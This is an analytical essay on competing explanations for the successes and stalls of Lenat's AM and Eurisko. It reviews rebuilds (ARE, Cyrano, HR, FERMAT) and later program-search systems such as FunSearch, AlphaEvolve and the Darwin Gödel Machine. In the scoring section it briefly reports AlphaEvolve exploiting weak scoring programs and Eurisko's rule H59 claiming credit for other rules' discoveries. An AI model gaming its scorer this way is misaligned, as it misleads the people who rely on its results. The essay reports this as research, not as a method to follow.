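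The knowledge explanation makes predictions that could prove wrong. With a large store of general knowledge and the same operators, heuristics and slots, Eurisko should keep finding good concepts for longer. Improving the slots without adding knowledge should help much less. Knowledge from outside a subject should also help within it, so a program exploring number theory would benefit from facts about physics or shopping. And learning should speed up as the store grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned on this. People would enter the first part by hand, the program would then learn more by reading and asking questions, and eventually it would make its own discoveries.

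Running Eurisko with and without the contents of Cyc was the obvious way to test the first two predictions. Lenat doesn't seem to have published such a comparison, so the knowledge explanation has the same weakness as his earlier ones, which is that he arrived at it by looking back at the runs it was meant to explain.

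## Rebuilding the programs: experiments that separate the explanations

By the autumn of 1987, nobody had tested any of the three published explanations of AM. Dietterich (1987) complained about this in *Lenat's AM program*, then proposed a fourth explanation, his "pet hypothesis", that AM's concept-creating operators produced a space "dense in interesting mathematical concepts". If this operator-density explanation is right, a program that applies operators like Compose, Coalesce and Repeat to a few sensible starting concepts will get many good results, however it stores its concepts or chooses which to work on.

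Dietterich drew three predictions from this. Heuristics should matter little, because a brute-force search with the same operators would take only polynomially more computation than AM's guided search. AM "very rarely" used code mutation, so the internal code should also matter little, and any other representation would have worked just as well. World knowledge should be irrelevant, because AM succeeded without it.

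The prediction about knowledge doesn't really conflict with Lenat and Feigenbaum, who were explaining why AM stopped. AM could have started well without common knowledge and still needed it later. Dietterich's hypothesis explains only AM's success. To explain the stall, he would have to add that the density falls as a program moves away from its starting concepts, and say why. The reason could be any of those Lenat had already given.

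Dietterich wrote that he was already running an experiment on his hypothesis, but it doesn't seem to have led to a well-known result. A later survey of discovery programs lists four projects that rebuilt or extended AM (Eurisko, Cyrano, ARE and DC), and Dietterich's isn't among them.

### What a few operators can reach

Dietterich's evidence came from Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University who had written a set of operators and applied them by brute force. This produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and iterated exponentiation without manipulating the internal representation of the starting concepts.

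This is less surprising than it sounds. Three of AM's own operators are enough to produce the whole list from the successor function, which adds 1 to a number:

- repeating the successor function gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and two more rounds give exponentiation and iterated exponentiation;
- coalescing turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring;
- inverting these operations gives subtraction, division, halving, square roots and logarithms.

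None of the eleven takes more than four steps. With three operators there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sequences of up to four steps, so at least 9% of them lead to something on Shen's list. The real share is higher, because some sequences are impossible (Coalesce needs an operation with two inputs). Shen's operators may have been different, but the example shows what Dietterich meant by a dense space. A program could try all 120 sequences without any method for picking the promising ones.

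His claim about polynomial time holds only if the good concepts are a few steps away. If each step offers b choices, reaching a concept k steps away takes up to bᵏ attempts, which is polynomial in b but exponential in k. By Haase's count, Divisors was five syntactic steps from AM's starting concepts. With 20 choices per step, there are 3.2 million possibilities, which a program checking a thousand a second would exhaust in under an hour. Single-symbol edits to a ten-symbol definition offer about 290 choices per step, so five steps give about 2 trillion possibilities, which would take 65 years at the same rate. Neither 20 nor 290 comes from AM. Operators that act on whole concepts usually offer far fewer choices than edits to code, which is one reason brute force could work for Shen.

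Dietterich's list includes neither divisors nor primes. Inverting multiplication gives pairs of factors, but a program still has to collect each number's factors into a set and pick out the numbers whose set has two members. So the brute-force result covers the arithmetic operations but stops just before the discoveries that made AM famous.

Shen developed the work into a program called ARE, which used "functional transformations" to derive new functions from old ones. Colton, Bundy and Walsh write in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics* that ARE did without many of AM's special-purpose operations and found more complex concepts, such as logarithms. Shen's 1990 paper reports that ARE reached all of AM's concepts. But ARE had a small set of heuristics, so its results don't show that brute force would have reached the primes.

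### A multiplication that repeated addition can't reach

Shen's results don't make representation irrelevant either. In *Purposive Discovery of Operators*, Sims and Bresina (1992) argue that Lenat's and Shen's methods both depend on a special representation of operator definitions that typically isn't appropriate for mathematical operators. Their program, IL, worked on a case where this approach fails.

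The case is Conway numbers, also known as surreal numbers, which include the ordinary real numbers along with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each is a pair of sets of earlier numbers, ⟨L | R⟩, and it sits between its left set and its right set. Zero is ⟨ | ⟩, with both sets empty. One is ⟨0 | ⟩, and a half is ⟨0 | 1⟩. Repeated addition can't define multiplication here, since nobody can add a number to itself an infinitely small number of times. The mathematician John Conway found this definition instead:

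x·y = ⟨ x_L·y + x·y_L − x_L·y_L, x_R·y + x·y_R − x_R·y_R | x_L·y + x·y_R − x_L·y_R, x_R·y + x·y_L − x_R·y_L ⟩

Here x_L stands for any member of x's left set, x_R for any member of its right set, and likewise for y. Conway wrote that it had taken him several weeks of hard thought.

IL found the definition by using the operator's purpose. Multiplication had to obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic and agree with ordinary multiplication on the whole numbers. IL generated candidates from simple to complex and discarded any that failed these requirements on examples. This filtering, combined with searching for parts of the definition separately, cut an intractable search to 3,468 candidates. The simplest survivor was Conway's definition, though IL's theorem prover was too weak to confirm that it was correct in general.

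The density of good concepts therefore depends on the subject as well as the operators. Repeat, for example, is an excellent operator for whole numbers but no use for this problem. The result also lends some support to Miller's suggestion that AM would have done better with goals. However, Sims and Bresina gave IL its goal as part of the problem, whereas nobody gave AM the goal of finding a multiplication with certain properties.

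### One code mutation in seven steps

Lenat and Dietterich disagree about how much AM relied on editing code. One way to check is to go through the chain from equality to primes and note which kind of operator AM used at each step.

| Step | What AM did | Kind of operator |
|---|---|---|
| Equality to "same size" | deleted a test from the definition | code mutation |
| "Same size" to numbers | built a standard form with Canonize | other |
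| Bag union to addition | restricted union to numbers | other |
| Addition to multiplication | repeated addition | other |
| Multiplication to factorings | inverted multiplication | other |
| Factorings to divisors | composed the inverse with a union | other |
| Divisors to primes | collected the numbers with two divisors | other |

Only one of the seven steps is a code mutation, which fits Dietterich's "very rarely". AM could have taken the last five steps in any language that let it restrict, repeat, invert and compose functions. Canonize is harder to classify. It used a note on what the definition of "same size" ignored, and it experimented with small changes to list structures, but it didn't edit the definition itself.

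But counting steps understates how much depended on the mutation. AM had no numbers until it had "same size", so without that edit the later steps would have had nothing to work on. The edit also fits Lenat's (1983) description of AM's edits, since deleting one line from a short Lisp function produced an important idea. Perhaps Lisp helped AM get into arithmetic, and the other operators accounted for most of its progress after that.

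Even the first step may not have needed Lisp. A general operator that weakens a definition with two conditions by dropping one of them would work in any language that keeps the conditions separate. Multiplication, which Haase put only one syntactic step from AM's starting concepts, didn't strictly need numbers, because one of AM's routes to it works on bags of any kind. Without numbers, though, AM would have had little reason to find multiplication interesting.

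Haase describes the last step of the chain a little differently. In his account, AM found that some factorizations were pairs, made a class of these, and looked for numbers with a factorization in that class. Taken literally, this procedure doesn't give the primes, because 12 also factors into a pair, 2 and 6. He probably means numbers whose *only* divisors form a pair. Either way, AM reached primes by intersecting classes, without editing code.

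The chain of steps that led AM to primes is a small sample, and people remember it because it worked. AM made about 200 new concepts, and nobody has published a count of how many came from each operator. If code mutation produced half of the other good concepts, Dietterich would be wrong about AM in general, even though he is right about the route to primes.

### Why AM used Canonize only once

Haase rebuilt the programs to understand them. His program, Cyrano, reimplemented Eurisko in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. He worked from the published reports, conversations with Lenat, and some hours with Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Haase reports that a prototype, which copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation, "duplicated about half of AM's reported performance", but he doesn't say which half. After Ritchie and Hanna's doubts, this is still useful evidence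 that a second programmer could reproduce a good part of AM's behavior from the published design. It doesn't test the Lisp-fit explanation, because Scheme is too close to AM's own Lisp.

Building the prototype led Haase to propose the closure explanation, that AM stalled because some of its operators produced concepts that the same operators couldn't work on again. His main example is Canonize, which AM used to get from bags to numbers and never used again.

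Canonize ran small experiments on "same size" using a fixed set of simple changes to lists. These worked well on bags with varied contents, but Canonize produced bags of identical T's, which Haase calls "structureless", and had nothing left to experiment on.

Suppose AM had later produced the test "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3". This test would group 2, 5 and 8 together, and the natural standard form of each would be 2. Canonize would probably have missed this. Reordering the T's in a bag never changes anything, and adding or deleting one T always changes the remainder. Adding or deleting T's in threes preserves the remainder, but that isn't a simple edit to a list. AM never mastered remainders, though Canonize may not have been the only reason.

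Fractions are a similar case. The pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6) represent the same fraction because 2 × 6 = 4 × 3. In general, the test is

(a, b) matches (c, d) exactly when a × d = b × c,

and the standard form is the fraction in lowest terms. Mathematicians build fractions, negative numbers and remainder arithmetic out of whole numbers in just this way, by treating different objects as the same when they pass some test. An operator that could do this repeatedly would have given AM a way into each of these subjects.

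Haase identified two faults in Canonize. It relied on "same size" sorting bags into classes but never recorded those classes as concepts that other parts of AM could examine. Its results were also a different kind of object from the inputs it could handle. In Cyrano he replaced it with a general operator that takes any relation and maps each object to the class of everything related to it. Under "same size", for example, a five-item list maps to the class of all five-item lists. The operations on lists carry over to the classes. Joining a two-item list to a three-item list gives a five-item list, so joining becomes addition on the classes. The classes are ordinary concepts in Cyrano, so the operator can be applied to them in turn.

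In 1987 this was still mostly a design. Haase wrote that "we can imagine" the new Canonize finding remainder arithmetic and fractions once Cyrano had made enough progress, and that the program hadn't yet advanced far enough for him to learn from it how to discard bad abstractions. He later completed a doctoral thesis at MIT under Marvin Minsky, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (1990). The 1987 version of Cyrano had also replaced Eurisko's representation language, and Haase planned to organize tasks differently, so if it had gone further than AM, the repaired Canonize would have been only one possible reason.

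The timing also fits the closure explanation poorly. Canonize had already made itself useless by the time AM reached numbers, yet AM went on to arithmetic, primes and unique factorization. The loss of Canonize better explains why AM never moved on to another kind of number than why it ran out of good ideas within number theory. Other operators, such as Compose, had the opposite problem. Compose works on its own results, but composing it with itself produced nothing of value.

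Haase knew this. He thought closure would keep a discovery program running, but the program would still need heuristics to avoid dead ends, and would have to revise them as its vocabulary grew. He treated Lenat's original diagnosis as a special case of his own, since AM's new concepts were output that its existing heuristics couldn't handle well. The two explanations differ mainly in the fix they imply. Lenat wanted a program that would keep writing heuristics to suit its new concepts, whereas Haase wanted to restrict the new concepts to forms that a general set of heuristics could already use.

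### HR: concepts from tables

HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, shows how far a program can get without mutating code. It stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new concepts by manipulating the tables. It then works out each new concept's definition from the steps it used.

Suppose HR has a table with rows (n, a, b) in which a × b = n. One of its production rules, *exists*, removes a column. Removing b leaves the pairs (n, a) in which a divides n. Another rule, *size*, counts the rows for each n, which gives the number of divisors. A third, *split*, keeps the rows with a particular number in them. Keeping the rows where the count is 2 gives the primes in three steps. HR has five more rules, including ones that find rows where columns match, combine two tables, and find what is missing from a table.

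With these eight rules, HR found all the types of number that AM had found and more than 50 well-known integer sequences. It also found some sequences that were missing from the standard online encyclopedia. One was 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and so on, the numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton's group thought HR had invented these numbers, then discovered that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. They are closer to recreational mathematics than to mainstream mathematics, but the group proved some results about them, for instance that the odd ones are all squares.

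This is good evidence for Dietterich's view that code mutation isn't essential to finding concepts like AM's, but it doesn't cover the part of AM's run where mutation mattered most. HR started its work on numbers with a table of factorizations of the integers from 1 to 100, which already put it close to the concept of primes. AM had to get from sets to numbers, then to multiplication and its inverse, before it had anything comparable.

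HR's tables also suit its operators. Tables make it easy to count rows and match columns, and many concepts in elementary number theory happen to come down to counting and matching. So HR's success could be another example of a representation fitting its subject, this time without Lisp.

Group theory, the study of sets with a multiplication that obeys certain laws, shows the limits of the fit. Colton and colleagues took 20 definitions from a textbook and found that HR had reinvented nine. Of the rest, seven needed better handling of subgroups, which are groups inside other groups, and four involved concepts from other subjects. A later version of HR that could work in several subjects produced the concept of a group with a prime number of elements, which needs both group theory and number theory. This modestly supports the knowledge explanation, though the missing knowledge was mathematical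 rather than everyday.

### Taking the guidance away

Experiments with HR also compared guided and unguided search. In nine two-hour sessions, Colton's group ran it on three kinds of algebra with three search methods: working from the concepts that scored best, choosing at random, and trying everything in order. They then measured the theorems HR had produced, taking a longer proof as a sign of a more difficult theorem.

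| Algebra | Average proof length: best-first | Exhaustive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 13.6 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Quasigroups | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Robbins algebras | 28.1 | 11.3 | 14.8 |

Guidance helped in every case, but the choice of algebra made a bigger difference than the choice of method. The random searches also scored best for surprise, which HR measured by how differently it had constructed two concepts that turned out to be equivalent. This is roughly what Dietterich would expect. Guidance gets better results from the same operators, but a program without it still finds plenty. There was only one session for each combination of algebra and method, though, and the best-first search had an advantage on theorem difficulty because it chose concepts partly on that basis.

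AM's user supplied some of its guidance, which also complicates comparisons with it. Naming a concept didn't change the concept's code, but it told AM that the user found the concept interesting. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh found that, of the 43 heuristics AM used to judge how interesting a concept was, 33 passed on interest from somewhere else. If the user named division, AM was much more likely to study the number of divisors and then the primes. Lenat had written that users could "kick AM in one direction or another", which is hard to reconcile with his description of the reported discoveries as "totally unguided". HR's users set its preferences before a session and then left it alone, so HR at least shows that a program can find such concepts without anyone naming them along the way.

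The best evidence so far on guidance comes from *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), in which Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues built a program called FERMAT with production rules modelled on HR's. They kept the rules and starting concepts the same and changed only the function that scored how interesting each concept was. Each run started from basic arithmetic and divisibility and lasted 60 seconds. They counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook each version found.

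| How FERMAT judged concepts | Average number found |
|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 4.44 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 5.93 |
| Scoring functions written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 6.46 |
| HR's preference for concepts with few steps | 8.55 |
| Best functions from an evolutionary search | 22.41 |
| The same search with reusable subroutines | 23.98 |

In the evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful scoring functions. The best found more than five times as many targets as random choice did with the same operators. This seriously weakens any strong version of Dietterich's claim that heuristics aren't important. The comparison with random choice is also a harsher test than Lenat's experiments with AM's agenda, where heuristics had already proposed every task.

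The advantage is partly built in, because the search evolved the functions on the same 180 targets that it used to score them. The result shows that good guidance for reaching known number theory exists, but not that a program could find such guidance in a subject where nobody knows the targets. Dietterich had already said that brute force would be slower, so testing his claim about polynomial running time would require measuring how the gap between guided and random search grows with the number of steps to a target. A fixed 60-second run can't measure that.

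HR's hand-written measures did little better than chance when FERMAT weighted them equally, and only the preference for short constructions helped much. So heuristics may matter even if most of the ones people write down help little.

FERMAT also ran into something like AM's stall. When it started from arithmetic, it found primes, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could rarely do anything useful with the primes. They call concepts like primality "bottlenecks" because a program has to pass through them to reach the next part of the subject. FERMAT doesn't write its definitions in Lisp, and its rules can work on their own products, so neither long Lisp definitions nor a self-defeating Canonize can explain its stall. Too many choices and too little guidance seem enough to stop a program at about the point where AM slowed down.

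The results for GPT-4o have some bearing on the knowledge explanation. GPT-4o was trained on far more text about mathematics and other subjects than Lenat could ever have typed in, yet its scoring functions did only slightly better than random choice on average. But FERMAT used that knowledge only through a short function written in advance. The model never compared a new concept with something from physics, for example, which would have been closer to what Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind.

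### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when they predict different results from the same change to AM. Dietterich made some of these predictions, and the others follow fairly directly from what Lenat and Haase wrote.

| Explanation | Write definitions in an awkward language | Remove the guidance, keep the operators | Add general knowledge | Let Canonize work on its own results |
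|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | little effect | few good concepts | helps if it leads to new heuristics | stalls a little later |
| Lisp-fit | few good concepts from the start | small loss early on, larger later | little effect | stalls when definitions get long |
| Knowledge | little effect | no clear prediction | keeps going much longer | stalls anyway |
| Operator-density | little effect | same concepts, more slowly | no effect on early success | no clear prediction |
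| Closure | little effect | keeps running, with more dead ends | little effect | reaches new kinds of number |

Shen's program, HR and FERMAT provide the nearest results to an experiment that changes AM's language. All three found concepts like AM's without editing Lisp definitions, which counts against the claim that AM's success required Lisp. But each had its own operators as well as its own representation, and HR and FERMAT's main runs began with multiplication or factorizations already in place. When FERMAT started instead with only zero, the successor function and equality, it reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. That covers a good deal of AM's chain of concepts, though starting with zero and successor meant that FERMAT had already been given numbers.

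FERMAT's fivefold gap is the best result on removing guidance, and it favors the heuristics explanation over operator density. Shen's brute-force search favors operator density for simple arithmetic. The two results are consistent if good concepts are dense near the start and rarer further from it, so that a program can begin with almost no guidance but needs more as it goes. Neither HR nor FERMAT cleanly tests the effect of adding general knowledge, and Haase's 1987 paper reports no run in which the repaired Canonize got beyond whole numbers.

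Running AM while varying its language and its use of code mutation independently would separate Lisp-fit from operator density, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. It would take four versions with the same starting concepts, heuristics and agenda. Two would keep AM's Lisp definitions, and two would use a language that makes definitions longer and clumsier. In each pair, one version could mutate definitions and the other could not. The experimenter would have to supply the concept "same size" to the versions without mutation, since they might otherwise never reach numbers.

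If the operator-density explanation is right, both versions without mutation should go on to the primes at about the original pace and find most of AM's other good concepts. If the Lisp-fit explanation is right, the Lisp version without mutation should miss many of AM's good concepts, and mutation in the clumsy language should produce mostly rubbish. A mixed result seems likely, with mutation important for "same size" and little else.

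Now that AM's source code is available again, this project is feasible, though large. A smaller experiment would also help. AM created each of its 200 or so new concepts by running a particular rule, so an experimenter could make the recovered program log that rule, then compare the share of good concepts that came from code mutation with the share that came from everything else.

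## Controlled comparisons in later program-search systems

The Lisp-fit explanation relies on the general claim that a program's hit rate depends on the match between its representation and the operators that change it. Researchers can test this claim without AM, using the many later programs that search for better programs. Their builders often remove one part at a time and measure the loss, a test called an ablation. Ablations can't show why AM itself worked, because none of the later systems has AM's operators, heuristics or starting concepts. Nearly all of them are also designed to raise a score that people have defined, while AM had no such target.

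### Random edits and locality

Genetic programming is the closest relative of AM's code mutation. It keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a task, and makes new programs by randomly changing or recombining the better ones. A representation has high locality if small edits to the stored form usually have small effects on what the program does. *A condition for the genotype-phenotype mapping* explains that locality matters because a search already close to a good solution needs small steps to get closer.

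Researchers can vary locality while keeping the available programs the same. One method stores a program as a tree and edits the tree directly. Another, grammatical evolution, stores a list of integers, each of which picks the next rule of a grammar. As *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023) points out, the meaning of each integer depends on the ones before it. In a toy grammar, 0 might mean "a sum of two expressions", 1 "a product of two expressions", 2 x, and 3 the number 1. The list 0 1 2 2 3 then gives (x × x) + 1. Changing the second integer from 1 to 2 gives x + x and leaves the last two integers unused. The same kind of edit to a tree, replacing × with +, gives (x + x) + 1 and leaves the rest of the program in place.

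The integer lists do badly. Ingelse and colleagues (2022), in the conference volume Evo* 2022, cite a study in which 90% of mutations to the lists had no effect on the program and the rest often produced a very different one, so the search resembled random search. This supports Lenat, since the lists and the trees can express the same programs and differ only in how well they suit the edits.

Good locality doesn't guarantee success, though. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) reviews work on a standard test problem, steering a simulated ant along a trail of food. Several kinds of genetic programming did little better on it than random search, partly because the problem has many misleading near-solutions. The paper also describes an experiment that tried other encodings and mutation operators for grammatical evolution, but these improved neither locality nor performance. The experimenters wondered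 whether locality helps at all, but they couldn't test this because locality hadn't changed.

AM may not have needed locality in this strict sense either. The small edit that produced "same size" had a large effect, and the edit was valuable because that effect was meaningful. Haase's term "tightness" therefore describes what AM had better than "locality" does, but tightness is much harder to measure because someone has to judge whether an effect is meaningful.

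### FunSearch: twenty lines inside a fixed program

In newer systems a language model proposes the edits, so they are no longer blind. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was the first of these systems to produce a new result on a well-known open problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its main task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different lists have a sum divisible by 3 in every position. For n = 2 the best collection has four lists, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists to choose from, and far too many collections to check.

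In FunSearch, people wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that builds a collection by adding lists one by one in order of priority and skipping any that would break the rule. The model rewrote only the function that sets the priorities, which was at most 10 to 20 lines long, and did not edit collections directly. Each request for a better function included two earlier ones that had done well. A scoring program then ran the new function and counted the lists in the resulting collection. After about a million attempts, FunSearch had a collection of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before.

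The skeleton limits which programs FunSearch can find, yet Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it improved results significantly. Without a skeleton, the model also has to recreate the known parts, and any mistake there can ruin the whole program. Lenat's slots had helped Eurisko in much the same way. FunSearch's language model had learned from a great deal of code, but in 2023 the system still benefited from short, well-separated definitions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also found that their results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model.

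People also made the most productive change to the representation. FunSearch had raised the lower bound on a related number, the cap set capacity, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning function, they noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, in four groups of three. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, a change FunSearch had no way to make itself. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), searching this smaller space quickly produced much larger solutions and led to the biggest improvement in the bound in 20 years.

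### AlphaEvolve and longer code

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by editing a program that searches for multiplication methods. The final version of that program took 15 successive changes to parts such as the optimizer, the error measure and the settings.

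Lenat's account of AM's stall implies that longer definitions should have made AlphaEvolve worse. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this on the matrix problem, and results were worse when AlphaEvolve could change only the error measure than when it could change the rest of the file too. A likely reason is that a language model can detect that two parts of a program depend on each other and change both at once. AM changed one place without checking the others, and the counting argument about long definitions assumes edits of that kind.

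In the ablation, however, Novikov and colleagues plot the score reached for a given amount of computing, averaged over three runs, not the hit rate. Individual edits to long files could fail more often but improve the score more when they succeed.

The same ablations also removed the store of earlier programs, the background information in the prompt, the instructions that the model wrote for itself, and the larger of the two models. Each removal worsened the results. Unlike FunSearch, this system benefited from a larger model, which suggests that editing longer code requires a better model.

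AlphaEvolve also improved code in a language poorly suited to editing. Novikov and colleagues gave it compiler-generated code, in a format meant for debugging and not for people to edit, and it made one important operation 32% faster. They did no matching run in ordinary code, so nobody knows how much the format hindered it. Still, almost all blind edits to such code would have broken it.

### What the search space is worth

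A system with a better editor is still limited by its representation if people still choose the space it searches. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. The other asked for a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asked for another batch. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six.

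Gideoni and colleagues then changed the problem instead of the method. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest upper bound on a constant from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the researchers' three methods also reached 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

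This strongly supports the importance of representation, but it combines two effects. One is that a larger class of functions can contain better answers that no search of the old class could have found. The other, which is what the Lisp-fit explanation is about, is that the same answers can become easier to reach. Separating the two would require making the problem easier to optimize without enlarging the class.

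The 11-dimensional kissing problem, where the aim is to find as many equal, non-overlapping spheres as possible that all touch a central one, was an exception. AlphaEvolve found 593, while the three simple methods found between 402 and 438. The simple methods therefore don't always match AlphaEvolve, although the gap may not be due to its search method, since it probably had a larger budget and more expert advice.

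Language models can also choose the search space themselves, with mixed results. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026) had four models turn word problems into optimization problems, each with a search space and an algorithm. The experimenters then replaced one or the other with a standard version. On two tasks with hard descriptions, replacing the search space raised every model's score by 0.082 to 0.781, more than replacing the algorithm did. (Most scores on the easy descriptions were close to 1.) In another part of the test, the models' own search spaces beat the standard one. So a model can sometimes find a good representation, but when it fails, a bad search space seems to be the main cause.

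### Scores, hints and what the model already knows

The scoring program is just as important. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting touching pairs gives no credit for near misses, so the team scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search did better. On other problems, AlphaEvolve exploited weak scoring programs, such as one that checked only at selected points whether a function was positive. Eurisko had the same problem earlier, when its rule H59 collected credit for other rules' discoveries.

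Georgiev and colleagues also changed a single sentence of advice. They were looking for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane with q² points. With no hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the sets left out about 94,000 points without the hint and about a million with it. The operators, the language and the scoring were the same in both runs. This result fits Miller's suggestion that AM needed goals, though it comes from only one problem.

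Expert hints in a prompt can also make one search method look better than another. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem three times with its usual prompt, which contains such hints, and three times with most of them removed. It reached the best known packing in all three runs with the usual prompt and in one of the three with the reduced prompt. The samples are tiny, but a system that competed without such hints would be at a disadvantage.

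According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that guided it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, report that preparing a problem usually took them a few hours at most. This may be because mathematicians' problems already come with a score, while scientists first have to work out what they want to measure.

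A language model learns in training some of what Lenat had to supply by hand. Novikov and colleagues note that older evolutionary systems needed handwritten editing operators, while a language model brings its own. But the model also restricts the search to programs it is likely to write, which *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) treats as a separate space inside the space of all programs. Familiarity matters more than brevity in these systems, so the model may hardly ever propose a useful definition that is short in Python but unlike anything in its training data.

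A success can also look more impressive than it is if the model saw the solution during training. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that newer models may have been trained on FunSearch's record-breaking cap set program, so a new model that quickly finds the 512-element cap set may simply be reproducing it. Gideoni and colleagues avoided this on AlphaEvolve's problems by using models whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's release.

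Outside knowledge helps by different amounts in different subjects. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared a system called DeepEvolve with and without the ability to look up research:

| Task | Starting score | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |

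About 90% of the gain in circle packing came without any research, but only a quarter of the gain on molecules did. This gives some support to the knowledge explanation, though the research was about the task at hand and not common knowledge.

Program search also needs guidance, even with a good representation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system that builds programs from typed pieces, where the types determine which pieces fit together. The full version chose pieces by how much they reduced the error, while the ablated version chose at random among all the pieces that fitted. In the guided search, 45% of the programs scored above 70% accuracy, compared with 2% in the random search. Both versions used the same representation, so the comparison directly measures the effect of guidance on the hit rate. The result contradicts any strong reading of Lenat's remark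 that well-matched operators need little guidance.

Choosing building blocks may be the best use of a strong model. *PACE* (2026) collects reusable pieces of algorithms, called primitives, and inserts them into new programs. Performance dropped severely when it picked primitives at random. Using a stronger model only to discover primitives improved results substantially, although this step used just 1.6% of the text the models processed. Lenat had likewise come to value new slots more than new heuristics.

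### Agents that edit their own code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly improve programs for outside tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits itself, as Eurisko did. It started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and change files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive. A second model, following human-written instructions, analyzed a task the agent had failed and proposed one improvement. The agent then made this change to its own code. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

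After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20%. Among other changes, the system had improved its editing tool and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The ablations used the same starting agent:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (a second coding test) | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
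| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The last column is a hit rate measured on SWE-bench, with a low bar for success, since an agent only has to not be broken. About half of the system's changes to its own code still passed this test, whereas Lenat reported that changes to Eurisko's control code always caused bugs. A model that understands code seems to remove much of the need to divide a program into small, safe pieces.

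Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better changes, accounts for a smaller part of the gain. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose from 20% to 39%, so 19 of the 30 points didn't depend on self-improvement in this sense. Removing the archive, which people had designed and the system could not alter, lowered the score by 27 points. These figures come from single runs on SWE-bench, so the exact shares are uncertain. A run of the full system cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as either of the two main ablations.

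Some of the improvements suited a particular model. The best SWE-bench agent raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent, evolved with a different model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but the second result hardly supports this. The gains may depend on how well the agent's code fits the model that runs it.

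The group's next system also lets agents rewrite the improvement procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 71%, but part of that gain came from learning the answer format, which the starting agent had gotten wrong. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0, but it reached 59% when people adapted its improvement instructions to the task. The new system did roughly as well as this hand-adapted version, since the difference between them was not statistically significant.

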